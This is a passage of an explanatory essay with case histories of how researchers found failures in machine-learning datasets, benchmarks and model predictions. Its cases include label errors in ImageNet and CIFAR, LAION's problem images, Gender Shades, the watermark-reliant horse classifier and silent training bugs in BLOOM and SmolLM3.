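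### What a search page could show, and what nobody could lawfully view

Birhane and Prabhu next examined LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million links to images on the web, each with its accompanying text. The German non-profit LAION released the dataset in August 2021, along with a public search page where users could type a word and see the images that a model rated as the closest match. In October, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that searches for harmless words connected with women or with particular ethnic groups returned pornographic images and demeaning stereotypes.

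Experience probably helped cut the detection lag from 13 years to two months, since two of the three researchers had just found similar problems in Tiny Images and knew what to try. The search page also made their task easier by letting them look through hundreds of millions of images without downloading any. Because it searched by the content of the pictures, a user could find an offensive image without typing an offensive word. The page could not show how common such images were, because its closest matches would look equally bad whether the dataset held fifty of them or five million.

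Researchers could not search for child sexual abuse material by viewing the images, because possessing it is a crime in the United States and many other countries. LAION-5B, the 2022 successor to LAION-400M, has nearly six billion entries. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of pointing to such material. He used the safety scores that LAION had published with the dataset to select likely links, and had software compare the images behind them with fingerprints of known illegal images. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from the picture, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. A Canadian child-protection organisation helped confirm the matches.

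Ordinary browsing would have been an impractical way to find these images even if the law had allowed it. If there were only 3,226 such entries, they would make up about one in 1.8 million, and a person would need to look at more than five million random entries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The true number was probably higher, because the fingerprints match only images that somebody has already found and registered, and many of the links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, from which it had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups.

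### Letting a model choose what to look at

Researchers can also use a trained model to find suspicious examples, as Google's team did with a frog labelled as a cat in CIFAR-10. Besides the confusion matrix, the team used a view that Wattenberg and Viégas, who led the group behind Facets, describe in a conference talk. The team arranged the pictures by the probability that the model assigned to the labelled class, and noticed many pictures labelled "cat" for which this probability was close to zero. They zoomed in on these pictures and found the frog among them.

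Wexler reports one other problem, in census data many people use to practise predicting income. The labels end with a full stop in the test file ("<=50K.") but not in the training file ("<=50K"), so a program that checks for exact matches would score a model wrongly. Facets Overview can sort features by how much the two files differ, and this sort put the label column at the top. A one-line command that prints the distinct labels in each file would also have shown the mismatch.

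Confident learning turns the search for the frog into a procedure. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten popular datasets. The procedure starts with a model's predicted probabilities for every example. The model must not have learned from the example's own label, because it might then repeat a wrong one. The researchers therefore divided each test set into parts, trained on all but one part and predicted the part they had left out, until every example had a prediction. (For ImageNet they used a model that others had already trained on separate images.)

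The second step is to set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "frog" is the average probability of "frog" over all the pictures labelled "frog". Models are less certain about some classes than others, and separate thresholds allow for this. A picture labelled "cat" counts as a probable frog if its probability of "frog" reaches the frog threshold. If a picture reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts as a probable member of the one with the highest probability.

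The procedure uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 test pictures are labeled "cat", of which 792 count as probable cats, 8 count as probable frogs and 200 reach no threshold. The procedure scales the first two counts up to total 1,000, which gives an estimate of 990 cats and 10 frogs. The total number of examples to flag is the sum of the estimated errors over all classes.

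Finally, the procedure ranks the examples by margin, the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. A frog labelled "cat" might have a probability of 0.02 for "cat" and 0.95 for "frog", which gives a margin of −0.93. If the estimated total is ten errors, it flags the ten examples with the lowest margins.

Northcutt and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the examples the procedure had flagged. Five workers saw each example beside typical members of both classes. The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it.

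| Test data | Flagged examples that people checked | Share confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 (a sample) | 75% | 10.12% |
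| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 (a sample) | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, people confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged cases, and the error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3 per cent. The procedure missed many errors. When experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending about 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 41 per cent of the flagged pictures and 16 per cent of the others. Since 89 per cent of ImageNet's pictures were unflagged, the true error rate was closer to 20 per cent than to 6. Most of the missed errors were pictures that showed two things but had a label for only one. Clear-cut errors, where a different label was correct, made up 3 per cent of the unflagged pictures.

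Confident learning would probably have done badly on the emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14. It depends on the model's predictions differing from the wrong labels, but a model trained on X-rays in which "emphysema" nearly always means air under the skin will learn that meaning, and its predictions will match the labels. The method is better at finding occasional slips than mistakes repeated throughout the labelling.

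Correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers agreed on a different label. NASNet-large, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' habits, including the bad ones. The selection of pictures may also have favoured models that resemble ResNet-50, because the alternative labels that the workers saw came from a ResNet-50's predictions. The two models that did best on the corrected pictures were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

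### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

Auditors have adapted the same idea to language-model benchmarks, which have answer keys instead of class labels. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had several leading models answer questions from fifteen benchmarks and inspected by hand the questions that any of the models got wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes were faults in the question or the key. The discoveries depended partly on more capable models, because the method became practical only once models made few mistakes. If a model disagrees with the key on a third of the questions, most of the disagreements are model errors and checking them is a poor use of time, but if it disagrees on only 2 per cent, a large share may be errors in the key.

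Some benchmarks collect wrong answer keys because of how their makers choose questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, and a question with a wrong key passes that filter easily. Its reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, a few months after the exam appeared, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used an AI system to search the literature, and human experts checked a sample of its verdicts. The exam's makers later estimated that about 18 per cent of the answers in a similar set were wrong.

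In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of tests that a model's program has to pass. OpenAI reported in February 2026 on an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that human developers had already screened for such faults in 2024. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and found flawed tests or task descriptions in at least 59 per cent of them. This does not mean that 59 per cent of the benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI chose the tasks that looked most suspicious. It does mean that at least 16 per cent of the 500 are. A company also has more reason to examine tasks that its model fails than tasks that its model passes, and an audit of failures cannot reveal tests that accept bad programs. (Researchers have found some flaws of that second kind by reading agents' transcripts.)

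### Searching the training text

Someone who browses will almost never notice duplicates between training and test data, as the sampling arithmetic showed, and the training text of a language model can run to trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine its authors built for text on this scale. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, like the words beginning with "inter" in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and subtracts to get the count. Halving a list of five trillion positions down to one takes about 42 steps, so a search finishes in a fraction of a second.

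A researcher can use a searchable index of a model's training text to check whether it contains a benchmark's questions. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched large collections of web pages and found many of the questions from several widely used benchmarks. A model trained on those pages could score well from memory. A tool that displays one document at a time would not have shown the overlap, because a page containing a test question looks like any other page.

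OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, starts with a model's answer. It marks the longer passages that occur word for word in the training text and links each to the documents that contain it. If the answer includes a false statement, the user may find a web page with the same falsehood. The match does not prove that the model learned the statement from that page, and the tool misses sources that express the same idea in different words. Outsiders can run this kind of search only on models whose developers publish the training text, which the companies with the most capable models generally do not do.

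### Curiosity or software

Researchers made several of these discoveries with little help from specialised tools. Chen, Bolton and Manning needed only a text editor, and Oakden-Rayner needed a screen, a random sample and a radiologist's training. Anyone who searched for the slurs in Tiny Images could find them on a public web page. When Viégas presented Facets to users of the statistics language R, she acknowledged that they could make the same displays themselves and that many probably did. One could argue from this that researchers found the failures because they were curious, and that the software they used was incidental.

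That argument is right about failures that were common and easy to display, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because software affects whether curious people find anything. Wattenberg and Viégas say that engineers do not usually get to see their training data, and that their first instinct when something goes wrong is to debug the program. Somebody who has to write a script before seeing any pictures may never become curious about them. In the small example of the frog, the team had no particular suspicion about CIFAR-10, and a cluster in the display made them want to look closer.

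Northcutt and colleagues paid workers $7.20 an hour to check labels and allowed about five seconds per judgement. At those rates, having five workers check every one of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would have cost about $2,500 in wages, compared with about $270 for the pictures that confident learning flagged. Many laboratories could have afforded $2,500 at any time in the preceding decade, so the lack of confident learning does not explain why nobody had published such a check. The same check of QuickDraw's 50 million doodles would have cost about $2.5 million, so confident learning was necessary for finding the individual errors there. But checking a few thousand random doodles would have been enough to show that about a tenth of the labels were wrong.

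## Case histories: failures found by breaking down predictions

A data viewer shows what is in the files, but some failures appear only in a model's predictions, and only after someone breaks down the average score. Researchers have done this by scoring groups separately, hiding or changing part of the input, and drawing heat maps. Finding most of the failures below depended more on a new question and the right labels than on software. The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag is the clearest exception.

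### Splitting by group

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female. Overall, the services were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time. The errors were very unevenly spread:

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
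| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Splitting the results by gender or skin colour alone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified 10.7 per cent of all women and 12.9 per cent of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

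The existing benchmarks could not have shown this. They had no labels for skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru added labels to two of them and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. The US government had designed IJB-A to be geographically diverse, yet only 22 of its 500 people (4.4 per cent) were darker-skinned women. On a test set with that mix, Microsoft's error rates would average about 2 per cent.

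Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Because the European photographs tended to be sharper, the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent and skin types varied most. On the South African photographs, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 23.8 per cent for darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else.

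A breakdown like this shows where the errors occur but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that skin colour may not be the whole cause, since it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

Once the faces were labelled, a spreadsheet could have produced the table in *Gender Shades*. A 2015 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already found that gender classification programs did worse on women. It also used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Researchers had lacked a suitable set of faces. The finding may even have influenced the software, since Wexler and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* when they explain why the What-If Tool lets users slice by two features at once.

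### Groups that nobody had labelled

Sometimes the dataset doesn't label the group that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example is a model trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, using ChestX-ray14, the dataset with the unreliable labels. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray.

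The usual score for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's overall AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

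A radiologist found the pattern by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not, which made the separate scores possible. The audit needed no display other than a list of errors, but the person reading it had to know what a drain implies. Someone may have suspected the problem earlier, because a November 2018 paper on pneumonia models mentions that others had already noticed the tubes in this dataset.

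Such an audit depends on the auditor's eye, and a rare but dangerous subset may contribute too few mistakes to form a pattern. The alternative is to list the important subsets in advance and label them all. On hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, this showed that a model which caught 98.1 per cent of fractures overall caught only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. It cannot reveal a subset that the person writing the list forgot. (Algorithms can also propose subsets, though a person still has to work out what their members share.)

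Later work supports the explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. The general problem remains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that slicing by recorded attributes is still the standard approach in medicine and that it misses failures caused by image properties that clinical records leave out. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models combining images and text that fail on particular diagnoses despite good average accuracy.

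### Splitting by hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. The model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined. When the researchers scored the model on each system separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its AUC was 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

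The joint score was higher than the score at either site alone because 34.2 per cent of X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues calculated this figure only after outside reviewers had read their analysis.

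They also trained a model to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

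To test whether the models exploited this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5 per cent pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and its patients differed from the others in many ways.

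This analysis required X-rays from several hospitals and a record of where each came from, but no special viewer. Splitting by hospital also cannot expose a misleading clue that every hospital shares, such as the chest drain. Within Mount Sinai, a model could perfectly separate ward patients from emergency patients. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues had the images all along but looked at them only after a suspicious result, and they write that these differences "only became apparent to us after manual image review".

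### Hiding half of the question

Researchers can also test what a model relies on by removing information that the task is supposed to require. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015, has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The first sentence, the premise, is a photo caption. The second is the hypothesis, and a model has to decide whether the premise makes it definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

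Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. One worker wrote the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The right answer is "definitely false", which a person needs the caption to know. Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a caption, and many workers did something similar, so a model can guess the answer from that word without seeing the caption. In the hypothesis from the same set that might be true, the woman is selling sticks to provide for her family. An invented purpose is also a clue, because captions rarely state one.

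The researchers trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network:

| Test on SNLI | Accuracy with the hypothesis alone | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |

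Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into pairs that their classifier labelled correctly without the caption and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three leading models, all given both sentences, scored 86.5 per cent overall but only 72.7 per cent on the second group. The instructions to the workers may have caused part of the problem. The sample caption in the instructions was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers replaced "dogs" with "animals" and added a purpose, to catch a stick. Both patterns appeared throughout the dataset.

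A data viewer would not have helped much here, because the bamboo hypothesis, like most of the others, is good English with a correct label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that such patterns exist only across the dataset as a whole, so nobody can catch them by inspecting examples one at a time.

The test was easy to run, so a lack of software can't explain why the failure went undetected for more than two years. The idea of running the test seems to have spread in the meantime. In 2017, researchers had beaten the best results on a story-completion test with a model that used only the two possible endings, and Poliak and colleagues say that such studies inspired theirs. A third group published similar results on SNLI in 2018. Poliak and colleagues also mention an unpublished student course project with the same finding.

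A good score on half the input proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but there can still be one when the score is bad. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant "true", while A with F and C with B both meant "false". Neither half reveals the answer on its own, yet a model that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence. Real data contains milder versions of this shortcut. When the researchers also gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, solving 15 per cent of the pairs it had previously missed.

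A shortcut in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the premises and found that models given both sentences often used the premises well, even where the hypothesis alone was misleading. The drop in accuracy from 86.5 to 72.7 per cent is consistent both with models using the shortcut and with models using the premise, since 72.7 per cent is still far better than guessing.

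The test has nonetheless become routine. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a harder successor to SNLI, includes hypothesis-only scores. The test is still needed now that language models write some of the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72 per cent on SNLI and 88 per cent on pairs written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's wording gave away the label as reliably as people's, if not more so. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest clues to a contradiction in SNLI.

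### Changing one feature at a time

A less drastic version of the same test keeps the whole input and changes one value. The What-If Tool automates this with partial dependence plots. For a chosen case, the tool sets one numeric feature to each of ten evenly spaced values between its lowest and highest, holds the other features fixed, and plots the model's ten predictions. A flat line means that changing the feature did not change the prediction in that case.

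The team that discovered its model was ignoring a feature probably found the problem this way. Wexler and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident. A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 random test cases and a model already in use to learn how different features affected its predictions. After editing some values by hand, the researcher saw in the plots that the line for one supposedly important feature was flat in every case. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in service. Training had gone normally, so the training curves would not have revealed the bug.

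This bug affected every prediction, so editing one case would have been enough to show that something was wrong. Anyone who suspected that feature could have checked it with a few lines of code. The researcher didn't suspect it, but the tool made it easy to go through all the features out of general curiosity. Wexler and colleagues say the bug had gone undetected "for some time".

In a second pilot, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted that version's training data and found that the later measurement was nearly always higher than the earlier one. This led the engineer to a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements. Any charting program could have shown the pattern in a scatterplot, but seeing the predictions side by side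 gave the engineer a reason to make one. Another team sorted its examples by how well its model performed on them and found patterns in the ones it handled badly. The tool's makers do not report how many pilot users found nothing.

Partial dependence plots work only for features that have a name and a value. The tool doesn't draw them for images, where a misleading clue might be a few pixels in a corner.

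### Heat maps and the horse

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method for drawing heat maps. It starts with the score that a model gives to a class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the layers. Each unit, one of the small calculations that make up a layer, divides its part of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit holds 6 points and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 points and 2 points. In symbols, the relevance of unit *i* is

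*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the points that reach the pixels add up to the original score. (In practice, researchers often add a small constant to avoid dividing by almost nothing, and the total is then only approximate.) The heat map colours each pixel by its points.

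*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, December 2015) used this method to compare two models on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that works from statistics of small image patches. The models were compared by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of an object above the rest. On horses they were almost level, with the network at 81.6 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier at 80.5 per cent. In a horse picture, the network's heat map highlighted the animal, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag.

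About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The benchmark's makers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures were especially likely to have a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed that the model relied on the tag. When they removed it from a horse picture, the model no longer classified the picture as a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. The same model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, much as the imaginary ship classifier relied on blue water.

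The tag went undetected for about eight years. A person who opened 14 random horse pictures would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but a copyright notice on a photograph is unremarkable. To find the failure, that person would have had to notice that horse pictures had more tags than other classes did, and then wonder whether a model relied on them. Bach and colleagues were studying how much models use the background, an old question in the Pascal competition, and had no particular suspicion about tags. They had to extend the method before they could apply it to Fisher vector models, and they reported the tag in the same paper. Covering parts of each picture in turn and rescoring it might also have revealed the failure, but the case for crediting a new tool with the discovery is stronger here than for any other failure in this section.

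Even with heat maps, a reader can miss a fault by looking at too few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all twenty classes by hand and overlooked one in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips that software had added to make each picture square. These strips were usually plain blue because they continued the sky. The researchers noticed the fault only after a program had grouped similar heat maps.

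### Heat maps that ignore the model

A convincing heat map may reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They randomized the layers in turn, starting with the one nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. A map that explains the model should change completely. Maps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change at all.

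In a second test, the researchers trained models on data with shuffled labels. These models memorised the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the model had learned its shape. Adebayo and colleagues compare these highlighted images to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a model. A person who sees the outline of a bird naturally concludes that the model used the bird to make its prediction.

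Layer-wise relevance propagation can have this problem too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common kind of network and under certain conditions, one version of it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Maps made by that multiplication still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of layers, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. The horse finding still holds because it doesn't depend on how the map looks. Pasting the tag onto an image of a car tested the model directly, much as Skaer used a second microscope to test the dots in the platelets.

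*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the sanity checks depend on the task. In its experiments on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed the checks. In an ordinary photograph with one bird in the middle, a trained model and a random one may both respond to the bird's outline, so similar maps are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. For the same reason, a researcher learns very little about the model from a sensible map of such a photograph.

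## Case histories: what training dashboards showed and hid

Failures can also begin during training, which researchers monitor on dashboards, mostly through the loss curve. The curve worked well for detecting collapsing runs, but it looked normal during several faults that damaged a model without stopping it from learning. Engineers usually found those faults by comparing two things that should have matched.

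### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, and a run diverges when the loss climbs and doesn't come back down. Meta had both problems with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and published its on-call engineers' log. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the log is 114 pages long, and the training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 on about a thousand GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the computing.

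In their 2022 paper on OPT-175B, Susan Zhang and colleagues described what the engineers did when the loss diverged. They returned to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model, and restarted training with a lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They used two other measurements to choose the checkpoint. One was the size of the last layer's outputs, which spiked around the time of a divergence. The other was the loss scale, a factor by which the program multiplied the loss because the model's 16-bit number format rounds very small numbers to zero. The program reduced this factor whenever a result became too large for the format, so a factor close to zero was a sign of repeated overflow.

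The engineers used the extra curves to help decide where to restart, but they would have noticed the divergence without a dashboard, since a rising loss is just as obvious in a column of printed numbers. The abstract of a talk on the project at @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists hardware failures as well as numerical instabilities midway through training.

Someone also has to watch the curve. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of silent errors, reports that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

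### BLOOM-176B and its mismatched copies

BigScience, an open research project that Hugging Face launched, also struggled with divergence. According to the project's notes, *Lessons learned*, one trial run hit a huge spike at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes several months of work on a model with 104 billion weights as a complete failure, and attributes the failure to the same 16-bit format that OPT-175B used. The largest number that format can hold is 65,504, so even 256 × 256 is too big.

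For the final model, BLOOM-176B, the team switched to BF16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range and lower precision. This required a new optimizer, the part of the program that uses gradients to update the weights. Olatunji Ruwase wrote it shortly before training began. The loss then fell fairly smoothly, so the team had solved the problem they had seen on the curves. But the new optimizer contained a bug that the curves did not reveal.

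BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs, and each copy of the model occupied 48 of them. The software split most layers into four pieces and put each on a different GPU. Each of the four GPUs also kept a full copy of the layer norms, small layers that rescale the numbers passing between the large ones. These copies started identical and needed identical updates to stay that way.

The bug was in gradient clipping, a safeguard against unusually large updates. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Its norm *g* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If *g* is above a limit *c*, clipping multiplies every entry by *c*/*g*. With a limit of 1 and a norm of 4, an entry of 0.20 becomes 0.05. Jiang and colleagues explain that the new optimizer clipped the gradients of the layer norms on the first GPU only. In this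 example, the first GPU would update its copy of the weight using 0.05 while the other three used 0.20, and the copies would start to differ.

The loss looked healthy because it correctly measured the model in training. Each piece of the neighbouring layers adapted to the copy of the layer norm on its own GPU, so the differences between copies did little harm while all the GPUs ran together. They would cause trouble when somebody merged the pieces into a single file, which keeps only one copy of each layer norm. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging raised its loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000.

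BigScience began training on 11 March 2022 and posted the curves on a public TensorBoard page, where anyone could follow the loss. According to Jiang and colleagues, the drift between copies of the weights went undetected for ten days, until developers came across it while investigating another error. By 24 March, thomasw21 had opened a draft code change, *Sync layer norm* (2022), to force the copies back into agreement. Accounts of the repair time vary even within *Training with Confidence*, which gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair in one passage and nine extra days for merging the weights in another.

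Hugging Face does not mention the drift and calls the training "surprisingly smooth and without major problems", which is a fair description of the loss curve. But the optimizer's change record, DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, lists several separate fixes to gradient clipping and gradient norms.

To find the drift, someone had to think of checking that the four copies matched. A few lines of code could have compared them on the first day, and the existing dashboard could have plotted the difference if somebody had logged it.

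### SmolLM3 and the repeated seed

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights. Dashboards helped with the first problems. Within hours of the start of training, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The hardware monitors showed slow disk reads at the same times, which led the team to an overfull storage system.

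The loss curve also led the team to a problem in their new data loader. After they switched to it, the curve looked noisier, and they remembered a shuffling bug from a few years earlier. They checked the loader and found that it read each document straight through, so a single long, poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. A team that didn't remember the earlier bug might have accepted the noise.

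The team relaunched and for two days saw no sign of a problem in the logs. At about one trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, they compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same stage. SmolLM3 was doing worse, although it had nearly twice as many weights and better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than the team expected.

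The team had already tested almost every other change, so they suspected the code that split each layer between two GPUs, which the smaller model had not needed. They trained a model of SmolLM2's size with and without splitting, and the split version had a consistently higher loss. The loss was higher because both GPUs had used the same random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates a model's initial random weights. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the two halves of each split layer started with related weights when they should have been independent. The team corrected this by adding each GPU's number to its seed, and restarted the training from the beginning.

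The fault had raised the loss all along, but nobody knew how low the loss should have been. The team's earlier trials with three billion weights had also split the layers, so they had the same fault, and their results had looked reasonable. Once the team had a run without splitting, ordinary loss curves showed the difference clearly. The team noticed the fault mainly because it had saved SmolLM2 checkpoints and had chosen to run benchmarks during training.

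At a later stage, the team chatted informally with partly trained versions of the model and discovered a different fault, which benchmark scores had not shown. Their data-processing code had deleted every system message from the training text.

### Rules that should always hold

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, 70 from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. User code and training frameworks each caused 32 per cent of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12 per cent each, and compilers 8 per cent. These shares cover only errors that somebody explained, so they may understate the kinds that are hardest to trace.

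Some of the mistakes were very simple. One user's program enlarged images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels when it should have made them 224 by 224. The loss and accuracy changed as they would in a normal run, but each step took much longer. Other users forgot the command that clears the old gradients before each new step.

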